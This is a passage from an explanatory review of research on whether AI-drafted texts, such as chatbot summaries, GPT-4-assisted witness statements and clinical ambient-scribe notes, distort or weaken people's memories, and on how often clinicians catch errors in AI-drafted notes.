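The generative chatbot's effect lasted for a week, but the gap between its group and the control group, which was asked no misleading questions, shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16 because the control group made more errors. The control group had already taken the first test, which asked about things like the tattoo. Some who were unsure a week later may have remembered the tattoo from the test. Or their memory of the video may have faded enough to make "yes" seem plausible.

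Chan and colleagues also reported that people who used the generative chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group, averaging 1.02 compared with 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 3. This comparison is hard to interpret. Every answer counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so the control group could have averaged 0.475 only if people with no false memories were counted as zeros. A group with more false memories would then have a higher average even if its members were no more confident in each one. The figures from a week later, 1.12 and 0.684, have the same problem.

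The test also couldn't distinguish false memories from trust in the chatbot. If a police chatbot refers to records of a tattoo, a person may reasonably conclude that there was one without remembering it. The final question asked whether people had seen the tattoo, which should have discouraged some of them from answering on trust. But the researchers didn't ask where people had learned each detail, or tell them before the test that the chatbot had been wrong. People who rated the AI as more trustworthy were not significantly more likely to accept its false details, which is slight evidence against trust as the explanation.

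The guard can delete the second man from the draft without getting a reply, so her situation is closer to that of the people who answered the survey, who accepted about twice as many false details as the control group. The generative chatbot would be a better comparison if she revised her report by chatting with a program that responded to her edits with arguments for its own version.

### A misleading summary

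Much of the same team later compared a chatbot with a written summary, which is more like a draft. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. The articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK (Hedrih, 2026, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*). After a short unrelated task, some people read an AI-generated summary of their article and others discussed the article with a chatbot. Half of the summaries and half of the chatbots mixed false points with true ones. A fifth group neither read a summary nor used a chatbot. Everyone then answered 15 questions, five of them about the misinformation, on whether particular points had appeared in the original article.

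The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their abstract that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. Each group had only 36 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Its evidence is equally weak for and against the claim that misleading summaries do harm.

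Asking people whether a point was in the original article tests memory better than asking whether it is true, because it directs them to the source. But trust in the summary can still affect the answer. A summary is supposed to contain what was in the article, so a reader who has forgotten the article can infer that a point in the summary came from it. The guard could likewise infer that a second man mentioned in the draft was in the recording.

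People who had talked to the misleading chatbot were also less confident in their correct memories than people in the honest groups. Chan and colleagues found no such loss of confidence after the robbery video. Participants in the later study had only an article to remember, so they may have had less to rely on when the chatbot contradicted it.

The same laboratory, MIT Media Lab, also reports an experiment in which 200 people looked at a set of images and later saw either the same images again or versions that AI had altered or turned into videos. Those who saw AI-generated videos of altered images had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the originals again. The laboratory's overview of this research covers three experiments and does not include a repeat of the robbery study.

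### Writing a witness statement with GPT-4

In a more recent study, *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), participants did help write the account. The researchers showed 28 people a 36-second security video of a confusing incident in a convenience store, apparently a robbery. Fifteen minutes later, each participant wrote a witness statement with GPT-4, using it however they liked. Thirteen used the ordinary version, and the other 15 used one instructed to ask open questions about whatever the participant mentioned, such as what colour a vehicle was.

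GPT-4 made some errors of its own, although nobody had planted any. The video had no sound, and when the program described a voice, one participant noticed and got it to change the text. Participants also recognised that a fire had been invented. They were much less sure about errors that fitted the scene, such as the number of people or the colour of somebody's clothes, and they tended to blame their own memory. The participant who had objected to the voice said of other possible additions, "I just didn't know how to correct it".

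The guard has a very similar difficulty with the second man. She would easily reject a fire at the club, but she might have missed an extra man beside a crowded door.

Participants relied on GPT-4 to very different degrees. Some submitted a statement it had written entirely, while others wrote their own and used it only to tidy the language. One who relied on their own memory pointed out that GPT-4 hadn't watched the video. Another seems to have overlooked this and assumed that their account was right because GPT-4 hadn't flagged a problem with it.

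An hour after writing, both groups scored about 24 out of 50 on a memory test. This doesn't show whether GPT-4 helped or harmed their memory, because there was no group that wrote without it. Zhou and colleagues had included such a group in a pilot study and found that people's recall changed over time even without GPT-4. In the main study, people who had used the ordinary version judged the intruder more harshly than those who had used the questioning one. But the groups didn't differ significantly on the other three measures of opinion, and this difference was only just significant, so it may be due to chance.

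The participants also had an advantage over the guard, because many of them described the incident before the program wrote anything and so had already tried to recall it themselves. Software that asks for an account without adding to it might even help witnesses. Dando and Adam's *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* reports that giving a brief first account to a chatbot improved what witnesses remembered in later interviews.

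### Would the same mistake from a person do as much harm?

None of these experiments told some people that a false detail came from an AI and told others that the same detail came from a person. The nearest test measured reasoning instead of memory. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking*, which reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total, found that a misleading AI-generated article influenced readers' reasoning. In the first experiment, some readers believed that an AI had written the article and others believed that a person had. According to Scimex's *How do we reduce the influence of AI misinformation?*, the article influenced both groups, and a disclaimer about AI made no difference.

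People don't seem to need a high opinion of a source to adopt its errors. In three studies reported in *Social perceptions of misinformation sources and memory* (Shao, 2026), participants learned a short narrative and then answered questions about it, some of them misleading. They gave lower ratings to interviewers whose questions contained openly false information, but these ratings were not associated with how accurately they remembered the narrative. If people were mainly deferring to sources they respected, the two would probably be associated.

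People may also forget an "AI-generated" label sooner than the text it applies to. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, showed 101 people 84 trivia statements on mock-ups of six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written content. In a surprise test, people recognised the statements well. But the researchers estimated that when people had forgotten which website a statement came from, they had practically no chance of remembering that AI wrote it, and a 12% chance of remembering that a human wrote it. They also remembered hardly any of the individual websites, so perhaps they had never paid attention to the sources, whereas the guard would almost certainly notice that software wrote her draft.

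Someone who edits an AI-drafted report could more easily lose track of which parts were hers. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they were worse at remembering how they had produced the ideas and sentences if they had used AI. They did worst when they had used it for only one of the two steps, a mix of human and AI work similar to an edited draft. They also tended to overestimate how well they remembered. The experiment did not test their memory of events.

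### What this means for someone who was there

The designs differ in ways that matter more for a reviewer than the differences between their results.

| Study | Did people see the event? | Did they have to correct the text? | Was the same error tried under a human author's name? | Could the test tell changed memory from trust in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearing and colleagues | No, they read a summary | Some had to look for errors | No | Unclear |
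| Chan and colleagues | Yes, on video | No, they answered questions | No | No |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | No, they read an article | No | No | Only in part |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes, on video | No, but they could edit it freely | No | No |
| Jones and colleagues | Some did, on video | No | The only author was human | No |

If the guard doesn't notice that the second man in her draft is an error, she will probably be more likely to mention him later than if the draft had been accurate. Errors in questions, strangers' written accounts and other witnesses' statements have all made people more likely to report false details, and nothing in the newer experiments suggests that errors from an AI are harmless.

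We can only guess how much more likely this is. The guard saw the doorway herself and knows she is supposed to find mistakes, so she should be better protected than most of these participants were. But unlike somebody who has read a complete summary, she can't treat an extra man as a mistake just because she doesn't remember him.

It is also unknown whether someone who correctly rejects a false detail can still come to remember it weeks later. In the experiment by Spearing and colleagues, the people who looked for errors presumably rejected some of them, and as a group they did better on the tests. But the group's improvement doesn't show whether individuals later remembered details they had rejected. To find out, researchers would have to record which errors each person corrected, then ask about those same details once the person has had time to forget where they came from.

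## Does letting a machine write the account weaken memory of the event?

A draft could weaken the guard's memory even if it contained no mistakes. Before her employer bought the software, she wrote her own reports, which meant going back over the evening, deciding what mattered and finding words for it. Now she reads a finished text, and if doing that work helped her remember the evening, she will remember less of it.

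A weaker memory of the event would mean forgetting, which is different from distortion. If one man came to the door, a guard who has forgotten how many came may say she doesn't know, while a guard with a distorted memory says there were two. But forgetting makes distortion easier because it leaves her with less to check the draft against. By the morning of a hearing, a guard who wrote her own report might still remember one man, while a guard who only reviewed a draft might not remember how many there were.

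### Words people produce and words they read

People tend to remember things they have produced themselves better than things they have only read. Psychologists call this the generation effect. Slamecka and Graf (1978) reported five experiments on it in *The Generation Effect*. In the first, 24 students worked through 100 cards. Half saw a word, the first letter of a second word and a rule linking the two, such as "rapid", "f" and "synonym", and had to produce the second word, "fast". The other half saw both words in full. Everybody said both words aloud. The students who had to produce the second word later recognised more of these words among decoys, and were more confident about the ones they got right. A second experiment found the same benefit whether or not students knew a test was coming.

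*Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) pooled 310 experiments and estimated that people remembered 58% of what they had generated and 48% of what they had read. The gap was about 14 percentage points when the same people did both tasks but 7 when different people did each, perhaps because people who do both concentrate on the items they have to produce and neglect the others. The smaller figure is probably the better guide for the guard, because software drafts all her reports.

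However, most of these experiments gave people little choice about what to produce. In recall tests without prompts, people remembered 48% of the items they had generated under loose rules and 30% of those they had generated under tight ones. A blank report form gives the writer a lot of freedom, so writing a report might help memory more than the average experiment suggests.

### From word lists to a doorway

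In these experiments, people usually had to remember the word they had produced. The guard produces sentences, but a lawyer will ask her about the event. In Slamecka and Graf's third experiment, students who had produced "cave" as a rhyme for "save" were better at recognising "cave" but no better at recognising "save". Similarly, writing "he pushed past the doorman" might help the guard remember her sentence more than it helps her remember the push. The comparison is loose, and when Slamecka and Graf used one word of a pair as a prompt for the other, the benefit was not confined to the produced word.

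The timing also differs. The students generated words as they first encountered them, like a doctor who types while the patient talks. The guard writes an hour after the event, so for her, writing is mainly practice at recalling it. Such practice usually strengthens a memory, though Chan, Thomas and Bulevich found that it could also make people more susceptible to later misinformation. Writing could also strengthen her mistakes, such as a wrong count of the men at the door.

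McCurdy and colleagues found that people who generated words were worse than people who read them at remembering visual details such as the colour of the lettering (54% compared with 59%), but better at remembering other circumstances, such as where they had come across the word. Producing words may draw attention towards meaning and away from appearance. This matters little to the guard, who isn't looking at the doorway when she writes, but it could matter to a doctor with a patient in the room.

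The generation effect gives some reason to expect that people who write their own accounts will remember events better, but it doesn't show how much better.

### Remembering who wrote what

*The AI Memory Gap* comes closer to the use of drafting software. In this experiment, people came up with ideas and sentences with or without a chatbot. The ideas were solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans. A week later, participants saw their sentences again, mixed with new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they had to say whether the idea had been their own or had come with AI help, and then answer the same question about the wording.

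| Source of the idea and sentence | Recognised the sentence | Right about the idea's source | Right about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own idea, own sentence | 97.6% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI idea, own sentence | 97.3% | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own idea, AI sentence | 94.7% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI idea, AI sentence | 87.9% | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The recognition figures fit the generation effect. People failed to recognise about 12% of the sentences when both idea and wording came from the chatbot, compared with about 2% when both were their own. They rarely forgot a sentence they had written, even if the idea wasn't theirs.

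Participants were worst at remembering an idea's source when they had put the chatbot's idea into their own words. They were right only 37.7% of the time, worse than a coin toss, yet rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100. When they couldn't remember where an idea had come from, they tended to claim it as their own.

The guard could easily create the same mixture. Suppose she changes "One of them shoved the doorman" to "One of them pushed past the doorman". She chose the new verb, but the second man came from the software. Months later, she may remember working on that sentence and conclude that she observed everything in it herself.

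But someone who suggests a way to reduce plastic waste isn't reporting an event they witnessed, so the experiment could test only whether people remembered whose suggestion it was. The guard's "two men" is a claim about a doorway she was watching. She could forget that the software wrote the sentence and still remember one man, or remember that it did and still come to picture two. Forgetting who wrote it removes one of the ways she might catch a false memory, but it isn't itself a false memory of the event.

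The participants also had less control over the AI's text than the guard has, because they had to paste in the chatbot's words and could then only delete from them. Rewriting a draft thoroughly might help the guard's memory more, but it would also make it harder to tell her words from the software's.

### What doctors have noticed

Some doctors who use ambient scribes think they remember their patients less well. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area in autumn 2024, and five described poorer recall. One of them used to reread an old note and have the whole picture of the last visit within 15 seconds. Notes written by the scribe didn't have that effect. The doctor wondered whether the layout was the cause, or whether it was "the act of taking notes that solidifies things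 in my brain".

If the layout is to blame, the doctor's memory of the visit may be as good as ever, and a better reminder would bring it back. If the doctor needed to take notes to form a strong memory, improving the scribe's writing won't replace it. Psychologists distinguish these two explanations. *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall*, a review of prompts that people make for themselves, describes the benefit of such prompts as related to the generation effect but subtly different from it.

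Writing notes had also helped the same doctor catch missed questions, because a note that looked too short was a sign that some were still unasked. Without that warning, a doctor may not notice the gap until the patient has left, and remembering the visit can't fill it because the question was never asked.

Another of the 17 described finding statements in a note and not knowing whether the patient had said them or the scribe had made them up. "I guess it could be 50/50," the doctor said. Huang and colleagues discuss this as a difficulty in correcting transcripts. The doctor's explanation was that they might not have heard the patient, which would be a lapse of attention rather than memory. Either way, the doctor, like the guard with her second man, could neither confirm the statements nor rule them out.

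For *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) interviewed 45 people, including clinicians, managers, suppliers and medical secretaries, about a trial in the English Midlands. A few users there also found that AI summaries, unlike their own notes, did not bring the consultation back. But the hospital clinician quoted on this point, who relied on letters to trigger the memory of a patient, only said they didn't know whether an AI-generated letter would do so. A family doctor complained that reading about the last consultation took five minutes, when a glance at their own brief notes would have taken 20 seconds. Some of the trouble may therefore come from the length of the summaries.

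*Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* (Ketchersid, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 doctors in California, seven of whom had never used the scribe. A few of the non-users valued writing notes as a way of thinking. One said that it "changes and solidifies your understanding" and sometimes produced an insight that hadn't come in the consulting room. That is a good reason to keep writing notes, but writing them may also change a doctor's memory of the consultation, because she may remember it partly as she later interpreted it.

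All three studies relied mainly on interviews, and none tested memory. A doctor can't know how well she would have remembered the same patient if she had typed the note, and she may blame new software for lapses she would once have overlooked. The figure of five out of 17 also doesn't show that 29% of scribe users remember less, because the other 12 may have had the same problem without noticing or mentioning it, and most of the group had used a scribe for less than six months. The interviews still give a plausible reason to test the effect, especially since several doctors in different places described the same loss.

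### What a doctor sees when she isn't typing

Many of the same doctors also said they paid more attention to patients, which should improve their memory. Ten of the 17 in Toronto said the scribe helped them listen and engage with patients, and two said they noticed more body language and other unspoken signs. One pointed out that a doctor who is looking at the patient can see rapid breathing or a sudden change of mood without asking. Doctors in the English and Californian studies also reported more eye contact, and some felt less distracted.

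People can't remember what they never took in, so a doctor who watches the patient instead of the keyboard could remember the visit better. Her memory might improve most for things that nobody says aloud. An ambient scribe leaves those things out, so she would be better able to fill the gaps in its draft.

But doctors don't spend all of the freed attention on the patient. Some told Huang and colleagues that they now look up old records, order medication or arrange referrals while the patient is talking. These tasks also distract them from what the patient is saying.

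Doctors who use an AI scribe sometimes still put things into words themselves. Several Toronto doctors described their examinations aloud so that the microphone would pick them up, and some summarised the whole conversation at the end. A family doctor in the English study spoke "as if there was a ghost in the room". If producing an account strengthens memory, speaking it may give these doctors some of the benefit they used to get from typing.

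This argument doesn't apply to the guard. She never typed while she was watching the door, so drafting software removes only the work she did afterwards and can't free her to watch more closely.

### Measuring the two effects

To find out whether doctors lose more from not writing than they gain from paying attention, researchers could use actors as patients. The actors would follow scripts that included silent signs, such as guarding a sore arm, so the researchers would know what had happened. They would then assign doctors at random to one of three groups:

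- doctors who type during the consultation and finish the note themselves
- doctors who use a scribe and review its draft
- doctors who have the scribe running but never see its draft, and write the note themselves afterwards

Neither of the last two groups would type in front of the patient, so comparing them would show what writing the note contributes to memory. The first and third groups would both write the note, so comparing them would show whether typing in front of the patient helps or harms memory. The drafts would have to be accurate, because otherwise the researchers couldn't separate forgetting from distortion.

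Some doctors in each group would take a memory test as soon as the patient left, before finishing or reviewing any note. Others would take it only a month later, since an early test would give them extra practice at recalling. Those tested later would answer first without the note and then with it. Their first answers would measure what they remembered, and the improvement would measure how well the note worked as a reminder. The questions would cover both what the patient said and what the doctor could only have seen, and doctors could answer "I don't know."

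If attention matters more than writing, the scribe users should remember more than the typists after a month, even without the note. If writing matters more, the scribe users might remember more right after the visit but less a month later. The result could also differ by type of detail, with scribe users remembering the patient's manner better and the treatment plan worse.

Researchers could then repeat the experiment with a few errors added to the drafts. If forgetting leads to distortion, scribe users should most often accept errors about the details they tended to forget in the first experiment.

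In a simpler test, some guards would write a report on a staged incident and others would review an accurate draft. A month later, both groups would describe the incident before rereading anything.

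## What do clinicians correct and miss in AI-drafted notes?

Doctors correct much of what ambient scribes write, but nobody knows how much they miss. To measure that, researchers would have to know what was wrong with each draft before the doctor read it, but most studies of real notes have relied on the doctor to find the errors.

### How often the drafts are wrong

Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial AI scribes on scripts based on recordings of 11 real outpatient visits. A medical resident read the doctor's lines aloud and a researcher read the patient's. Several readings of each script produced 44 draft notes. The residents then found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 drafts. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. One draft, for example, omitted which ear the doctor had examined. Only ten of the 127 errors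 were additions like the guard's second man.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied real consultations in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. Thirty-one doctors at the University of California, Davis volunteered to use a scribe for two months in 2024, and they rated 356 of the drafts it wrote about their own patients. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and information from the visit that didn't belong or was attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. They had no concerns about 68% of the drafts, but thought 19 (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. In one of these, the scribe wrote that a patient had diabetes when she didn't, and in another it added an instruction to start taking aspirin.

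Family doctors in the UK also report frequent errors. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,003 of them in August 2025, including 141 who used a scribe. Of these users, 32% said errors occurred often or always, and 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant, while 14% said they had significant or critical implications. Many found errors more common when several patients or carers were in the room.

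These figures are hard to compare because people disagree about what counts as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to compare the resulting 565 notes with the transcripts. One model proposed errors, and then two models tried to refute each one. By this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. When the researchers applied different standards to a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%.

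Some of these errors should be easy for the doctor to spot. Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, including one in which the doctor had said aloud that an examination was impossible. Others would be easier to miss because, like the extra person in the witness statements written with GPT-4, they fit what the reader expects. One note recorded a heart tracing as done when the doctor had only planned it, and another turned "yesterday" into a specific date.

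### What doctors change

Most edits concern clinical facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes edited by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders for them, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses. A passage could fall into more than one category.

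Doctors also correct wording that is too strong, the fault most like the guard's "shoved". Only 4% of the passages changed in certainty, for example from "due to" to "likely due to". But *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) reports that when clinicians replaced part of a draft, they added cautious wording more often than they removed it. So at least some of them notice when a draft is more certain than they were.

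In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians at the same institution about why they edited drafts. Some edits corrected serious mistakes. One draft had recorded an organ transplant as the patient's when it was her spouse's, and another had included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy because a nurse had come in to ask about it. But not every edit meant that the draft was wrong. Clinicians also added details that insurers required, shortened long paragraphs and replaced everyday words with medical terms. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" for legal protection.

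A doctor may check a note and still leave it unedited. Taylor and colleagues had editing figures for 960 notes, of which 14.9% had no edits. The median note had 9% of its words changed, but individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, takes these figures as a sign that doctors check less carefully when software is usually right. That may be so, but the doctors had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so a careful reviewer could easily have left 15% unedited.

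### When researchers know where the errors are

In 2025, Biro and several colleagues also published an experiment with known errors in *npj Digital Medicine*, using AI-drafted replies to patients' messages instead of clinical notes. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor corrected all four.

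The errors weren't all subtle. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a reply that failed to flag signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. No more than nine sent any one draft unedited, so at least four doctors edited each draft but left its error in. Edits may show that somebody read a draft, but they don't show that the reader caught its mistakes.

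These doctors could check each draft against the patient's message and their own medical knowledge. They hadn't witnessed anything the drafts described, so a changed memory of an event can't explain why they missed the errors. An error in a signed clinical note may mean that the draft altered the doctor's memory of the consultation, but doctors also miss many errors when they have no memory of a consultation to alter.

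The figure of two-thirds may not apply to clinical notes. Having been at the consultation should help a doctor review the note, but she usually can't reread what the patient said. Reviewers can also do much better with some kinds of text. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

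Doctors often ignore AI drafts when they are free to do so. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes trials in working clinics in which staff used between 12% and 36% of the drafted replies. In one trial, they used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. The experiment with known errors may therefore overstate how many mistakes reach patients, but it shows that doctors who review a draft can miss most of its errors.

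### Trusting the draft and starting from it

After the experiment, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts. Their trust was usually reasonable, since 14 of the 18 drafts contained no significant errors. The researchers suggested that the doctors may have become less vigilant because so few drafts had significant errors. This loss of vigilance, called automation bias, can get worse as software becomes more reliable.

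In the study by Taylor and colleagues, about one draft in 19 had a potentially serious error. A doctor who used that scribe for 20 patients a day would get about one such draft daily. If the software improved until only one draft in 200 had such an error, she would get one every two weeks and might stop looking for them. But she would still be better off with the improved software. Even if she caught none of its serious errors, only one in 200 of her final notes would contain one, compared with about one in 28 if she used the original software and caught a third of its serious errors.

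Anchoring is a different problem, and it can affect people who are paying close attention. People who start from a suggested number or phrase tend to adjust it too little. Suppose a patient says she gets headaches "now and then", and the draft describes them as "frequent". A doctor who would have written "occasional" on her own might change this to "fairly frequent". The note would still be wrong, even though she noticed the error. Something similar may have happened in the experiment on the kidnapping film, where people who corrected a false answer often did not go all the way back to their original one.

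There is little direct evidence that clinicians anchor on AI drafts. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiation oncologists' replies to patients became more consistent with AI assistance. Anchoring could explain this, because everyone started from the same text, but so could a good draft that reminded each doctor to include the same advice.

Automation bias and anchoring can happen without changing the doctor's memory. If someone asked her about the headaches the next day without showing her the note, she might still say "occasional".

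### Noticing what isn't there

Biro's team thought omissions might be the hardest errors to identify. To notice one, a doctor has to recall the missing detail unprompted, which gets harder if she has seen several other patients since.

Forgetting may not be the only reason reviewers miss omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues tested AI models that had the full transcript of a consultation and so didn't need to remember it. Each model scored two versions of a note, one of which had an error. The models gave the flawed version the lower score 79–94% of the time when it contained added or altered information, but only 50–63% of the time when something was missing, depending on the task setup. Guessing would give 50%. The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues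 argue that asking whether anything is missing gives a reviewer nothing specific to check.

People may not share this weakness as strongly. Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors who reviewed the patient messages caught omissions about as often as other errors. Perhaps they knew from their training what a good reply should contain. A doctor who recognises the signs of a blood clot knows that the reply should tell the patient to get urgent help. But she can't know from her training that a particular patient mentioned waking up at night. Omissions may therefore be harder to spot in notes about one's own consultations, though these studies don't test this.

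Facts are also repeated within notes, which can hide an omission. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of 1,791 facts in clinical notes appeared in more than one place. If a scribe mentions an examination finding under the diagnosis but leaves it out of the examination section, a reviewer may think the note has covered it. Another doctor who reads only the examination section would miss it.

### When the reviewer decides what counts as an error

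The doctors in the study by Taylor and colleagues judged the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. Suppose a patient says her headaches began when she changed jobs, but the draft records that they began when she changed medication. The doctor reads the draft, comes to remember the conversation that way and reports no errors. Taylor and colleagues would then count the draft as accurate, because relying on the doctor's judgement can't reveal an error she has come to believe.

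The same is true of an error she skims past, or one she accepts because she assumes the microphone picked up the words better than she did. The study would also count an error if she misremembered the visit and "corrected" a true statement. So its figures don't show how many errors she missed, or why.

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors' own perspectives could have biased their ratings, and suggest that future studies compare notes with recorded transcripts. They also say that same-day reviews should have reduced recall problems. That should help with forgetting, but it may not prevent the draft from changing what doctors remember, since many of the older experiments found a misinformation effect within minutes.

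The scribe test by Biro's team had a better standard available, because the scripts recorded exactly what everyone was supposed to say. But the residents who had read the scripts aloud also looked for the errors, and Biro doesn't report a separate line-by-line comparison with the scripts, so the true number of errors could be higher than 127.

| Study | Who looked for errors? | Independent record of the event? | Could it show what a reviewer who was there had missed? |
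|---|---|---|---|
| Biro, test of scribes | Residents who had read the scripts aloud | Yes, the scripts | Not as reported |
| Taylor and colleagues | The doctors who saw the patients | None used as the standard | No |
| Blease and colleagues | Doctors, reporting from experience | No | No |
| Guo and colleagues, study of edits | Researchers comparing drafts with final notes | No | No |
| Fox and colleagues, test of scribes | AI models, with clinicians checking samples | Yes, the transcripts | No, because no clinician reviewed and signed the notes |
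| Experiment with patient messages | Researchers who knew the errors | Not applicable, but the errors were known | No, because the doctors hadn't witnessed an event |

Fox and colleagues compared notes with transcripts and found omissions in 15.4% of them. The doctors in the study by Taylor and colleagues, relying on memory, reported a similar figure of 18%. The similarity could easily be a coincidence, because the studies used different consultations and different definitions of an omission, and Fox and colleagues deliberately set a strict standard for counting errors. It therefore doesn't show that the doctors missed few omissions, though one might expect their figure to be much lower if they had missed many.

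To check the AI models' work in that study, Fox and colleagues showed two clinicians a mixture of errors that the models had confirmed and possible errors that they had rejected, without saying which were which. One clinician judged 29 of 30 items to be real errors, and the other judged all 16 to be real. Fox and colleagues say they can't tell whether nearly all of the items were real errors or whether clinicians tend to accept whatever someone asks them to check.

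A recording would settle many of these questions, but not all. In *Actionable Feedback* (2026), Jeong, Byun and colleagues analysed notes from 30,000 visits recorded by a commercial scribe. They estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one edit unsupported by the information available to the software. Nobody could tell from the audio alone whether such an edit added something the doctor had seen but not mentioned, a test result that arrived later or a false memory.

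Doctors' own notes aren't a perfect standard either. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the consultations and found at least one important discrepancy in every note. So errors in signed AI drafts don't prove that doctors would have written more accurate notes themselves.

Repeating the experiment with actors as patients, but with errors added to the drafts, would show what doctors miss in notes about their own consultations. In *From authoring to editing*, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) propose similar simulations, partly to train medical students and junior doctors. They note that the published evidence on scribes mostly concerns time saved and workload, and doesn't measure whether clinicians catch the scribes' errors.

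### Counting corrections

Hospitals need to monitor AI scribes, and edits are easy to count. Taylor and colleagues used the percentage of words changed as a secondary measure of quality. But the number of corrections depends on both how many errors a draft contains and how many the reviewer catches.

In a hypothetical example, every draft contains three errors and the reviewer catches one in three, so a manager who counts corrections sees only a third of the errors. A year later, the reviewer trusts the software more and catches only one error in six, which is one correction for every two notes. The manager concludes that the software now makes half as many errors, although each draft still contains three.

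The count would also fall if the drafts had begun to change what she remembered. The manager couldn't tell which explanation was right, or whether the software had actually improved. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking unedited notes as well as heavily edited ones, because a change might show that doctors have become less vigilant. That is a sensible warning sign, but someone would still have to investigate the cause.

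The amount clinicians edit a draft can be a poor guide to its errors. The pilot's ear, nose and throat specialists found nothing wrong with the 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their 21 notes with editing figures. Family doctors changed a median of only 8.3%, although they had rated some of their drafts quite poorly. The numbers for the specialists are small, but much of their editing was probably for style or the needs of their specialty.

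Editing AI-drafted notes doesn't necessarily improve them. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), doctors edited and approved notes by an AI system that had conducted the initial consultations. They made frequent edits, but an independent panel found no statistically significant improvement in measures such as the quality of the diagnoses and treatment plans. These measures may have been too crude to detect a benefit.

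Fox and colleagues report that in Great Britain, an AI scribe that only summarises a consultation doesn't count as a medical device, because a clinician reviews the summary. NHS England tells organisations to obtain the supplier's error rate and to audit their own notes. If the supplier calculates that rate from doctors' corrections, the rate will leave out every error the doctors missed. An audit that asks the same doctors whether their signed notes are accurate will probably miss many of the same errors.

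### Teaching software with corrections

Edits can also serve as training data, with the edited version as an example of what the software should have written. Jeong and colleagues describe earlier work of this kind. One team had a program infer users' preferences from simulated edits to summaries and emails. Another trained a model on clinicians' edits to summaries of patient visits, treating every edit as correct.

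Jeong and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails. Because real clinicians' edits aren't publicly available, they used three fairly small language models to draft summaries of hospital stays and a larger model to edit each draft to match what a clinician had written about that stay. They trained the small models on the edited versions. The models became better at including what the clinicians had included, but they also made more claims that the patients' records didn't support. On a five-point scale of accuracy, one model's average fell from 3.39 to 1.94.

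Some of the clinicians' edits added details that they knew but that weren't in the records given to the models. A model trained to reproduce such details learns to add similar ones without evidence. When Jeong and colleagues removed these unsupported edits before training, the models kept much of the improvement and mostly avoided the extra unsupported claims.

This filter can't supply a correction that nobody made. If a reviewer corrects one of three errors in a draft, the software learns to avoid that one, but the other two stay in the training data as if they were correct. The experiment didn't include this problem because the model that made the edits was given the clinician's text and instructed to match it, whereas a real reviewer has no such text to copy. If reading drafts also makes people believe plausible errors, those are the errors most likely to stay in the training data. The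 software might then make fewer obvious mistakes but keep making the ones that reviewers accept.

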